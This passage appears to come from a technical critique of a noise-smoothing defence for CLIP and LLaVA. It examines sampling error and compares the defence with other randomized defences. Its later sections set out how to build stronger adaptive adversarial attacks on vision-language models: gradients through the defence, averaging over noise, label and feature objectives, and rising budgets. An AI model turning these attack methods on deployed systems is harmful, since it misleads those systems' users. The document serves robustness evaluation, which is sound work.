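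The direct attack on CLIP suggests that a better attacker would do more damage than the multimodal attacks did. It pushed 94.6% of features below a similarity of 0.5 with an ℓ2 budget of 8, against twice as much smoothing noise. The multimodal attacks had an ℓ2 budget more than four times as large, yet the average similarity stayed near 0.6. The comparison is rough because the tests used different encoders, features and objectives. The multimodal attacks probably also did less damage because they were poorly adapted to the smoothing. Xia and colleagues call the setting white-box, meaning that the attacker knows the model, but they ran each attack in its "original best configurations", which its designers had chosen for other models.

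### Eight noisy copies instead of the full average

The theorem applies to f̂, the average over all possible noise, but the deployed system averages eight noisy copies. On an A6000 graphics card, each image took 0.53 seconds with one copy, 0.89 with eight and 4.04 with 64.

The typical error of the eight-copy average follows from the variance of the noisy features. For features of length 1, its root-mean-square distance from the full average is

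√( (1 − ‖f̂(x′)‖²) / 8 )

This distance is 0.19 if f̂(x′) has length 0.85, and 0.24 if it has length 0.73, which fits the captioning results. Most of the error is perpendicular to the clean feature, so it changes the cosine similarity by less than these distances. In the captioning example, using eight copies instead of the full average lowers the predicted similarity by about 0.03.

These are averages, and a single run can do worse. For example, an encoder might return the clean feature for three-quarters of noisy copies and its opposite for the rest. The full average then points in the clean direction, so its cosine similarity to the clean feature is 1. With eight copies, the average points the opposite way in about 3% of runs and is zero in another 9%. A real encoder should do much better because it scatters its features over many directions, but the theorem does not assume such scatter.

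A guarantee for the deployed average would need an extra allowance for sampling error. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a defender would need about 1,400 copies to ensure, with 99.9% confidence, that the inner product with the clean feature is no more than 0.1 below its expected value. This would take more than a minute per image at the measured speed. With eight copies, the allowance is larger than 1, so the bound is useless. A defender can still compute S(x) separately from thousands of copies, but the resulting certificate covers the full average, not the output of one eight-copy run.

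Averaging over noisy copies also added little to the measured accuracy. In the first version of the paper, with a lightweight denoiser, LLaVA's accuracy under FOA-Attack was 84.4% with one noisy copy, 87.8% with eight and 86.8% with sixteen. A single random draw disrupted the attack almost as well as several, which would be unlikely if the attacker had found a perturbation that worked across most noise draws.

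### What stronger attacks did to other randomized defences

Diffusion purification is a close comparison, because it also adds noise to an image and then removes the noise before passing the image to the model. DiffPure, an early version, reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how later tests found that such results were overestimated. The standard attack on these systems now averages gradients over the defence's random choices, a method known as expectation over transformation.

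The original DiffPure attack had used approximate gradients, because storing every step of the purification takes too much memory. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, save only the image at each step and recompute the rest when they need it. This gives exact gradients with little memory. They averaged gradients over 20 random draws and compared their attack with DiffAttack, an earlier method that uses a substitute loss. These are the defended classifier's accuracies in percent:

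| Attack | One purification per image | Average of 50 purifications |
|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | 55.5 | 61.6 |
| Exact gradients | 45.7 | 42.8 |

Averaging over more purifications helped the defence against DiffAttack but hurt it against the stronger attack, because averaging makes the more common outcome even more likely. If the classifier gets an attacked image right in 60% of single runs, the average of 50 runs will usually be right, but at 40% it will usually be wrong. The slight rise in LLaVA's accuracy with more noisy copies fits the first case, although averaging can also help on clean images.

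Xia and colleagues' module is much easier to attack with exact gradients than DiffPure is, because the module runs its denoiser only once per noisy copy. Memory limits therefore don't prevent a full test.

*SmoothShift* (Chen, Ouyang and Wu, 2026) tests a defence on LLaVA itself. The defence lightly blurs the image and then randomly shifts, rotates or rescales it. On TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, the defended model's accuracy was 45.8% without an attack and 42.4% under an attack at 4/255 that was not adapted to the defence. The undefended model's accuracy under attack was 10.9%.

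Attacks that ignore a defence can be very fragile. In one example from Chen and colleagues, shifting the attacked image by three pixels restored the correct answer without any added noise. When they let the attacker differentiate through the defence and average over random configurations, the defended model's accuracy fell, and averaging over more configurations generally lowered it further. Accuracy stayed above that of the undefended model, so some of the protection was real. Some of the protection from feature smoothing could also survive such an attack, but no comparable test has established how much.

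An attack on the undefended model is a fair test if the defender claims protection only against attackers who do not know about the defence. *Beyond False Stability* (2026), which studies defences for CLIP, states this assumption. A white-box claim needs an attack adapted to the defence, and even that can be too weak. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, almost all of which had already been tested by their own designers with adaptive attacks. A common mistake was to reuse an attack built for an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

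### What an adequate test needs

The attacker needs gradients through the whole defence, fresh noise at each step and several random starts. The evaluator needs to score the final attack on new noise, and can find how many noise draws and attack steps are enough by doubling both until accuracy stops falling.

The attacker also needs several objectives. Feature attacks target the image embedding and LLaVA's patch tokens, while claims about accuracy require a label attack. For CLIP, the label attack raises a rival label's score through the trained layer, and for LLaVA it lowers the probability of the correct answer. Chen and colleagues used this kind of answer loss in their main tests, where they ran up to five rounds of 100 steps on each image and kept its worst score.

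Other attacks can show whether the gradients are misleading. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) tested a randomized CIFAR-10 classifier with Square Attack, which uses only the model's output scores. Accuracy was 81.8% under Square Attack and 76.6% under an ensemble of gradient attacks averaged over the randomness. The gradient attacks were stronger, as expected. If Square Attack had been stronger, the classifier would probably have had a weakness that misleading gradients kept the other attacks from finding. At large budgets, exact gradients may not be the best choice. *Keep It Real* (2025) found that at 16/255, an attack using a substitute network's gradients sometimes beat one using the true gradients of a compression-based defence.

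The evaluator should also raise the budget until the defence fails. An attacker with no limit can replace the image with another one, so accuracy must eventually collapse if the attack works. The direct feature attack passes this check, since almost no features survive at a budget of 16. The classification result fails it because accuracy hardly moves, which is reason enough to run a label attack before drawing any conclusion about the classes.

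Such a test is feasible. With 20 noise draws, 100 steps and five random starts, an attack needs 10,000 forward and backward passes per image. In LLaVA's timing results, each extra noisy copy took about 0.056 seconds. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward one, the feature attack would take about 28 minutes per image, or roughly 230 hours for 500 images on one graphics card. A label attack through LLaVA's language model would take longer, but the evaluator could average the noisy features first and run the language model only once per step.
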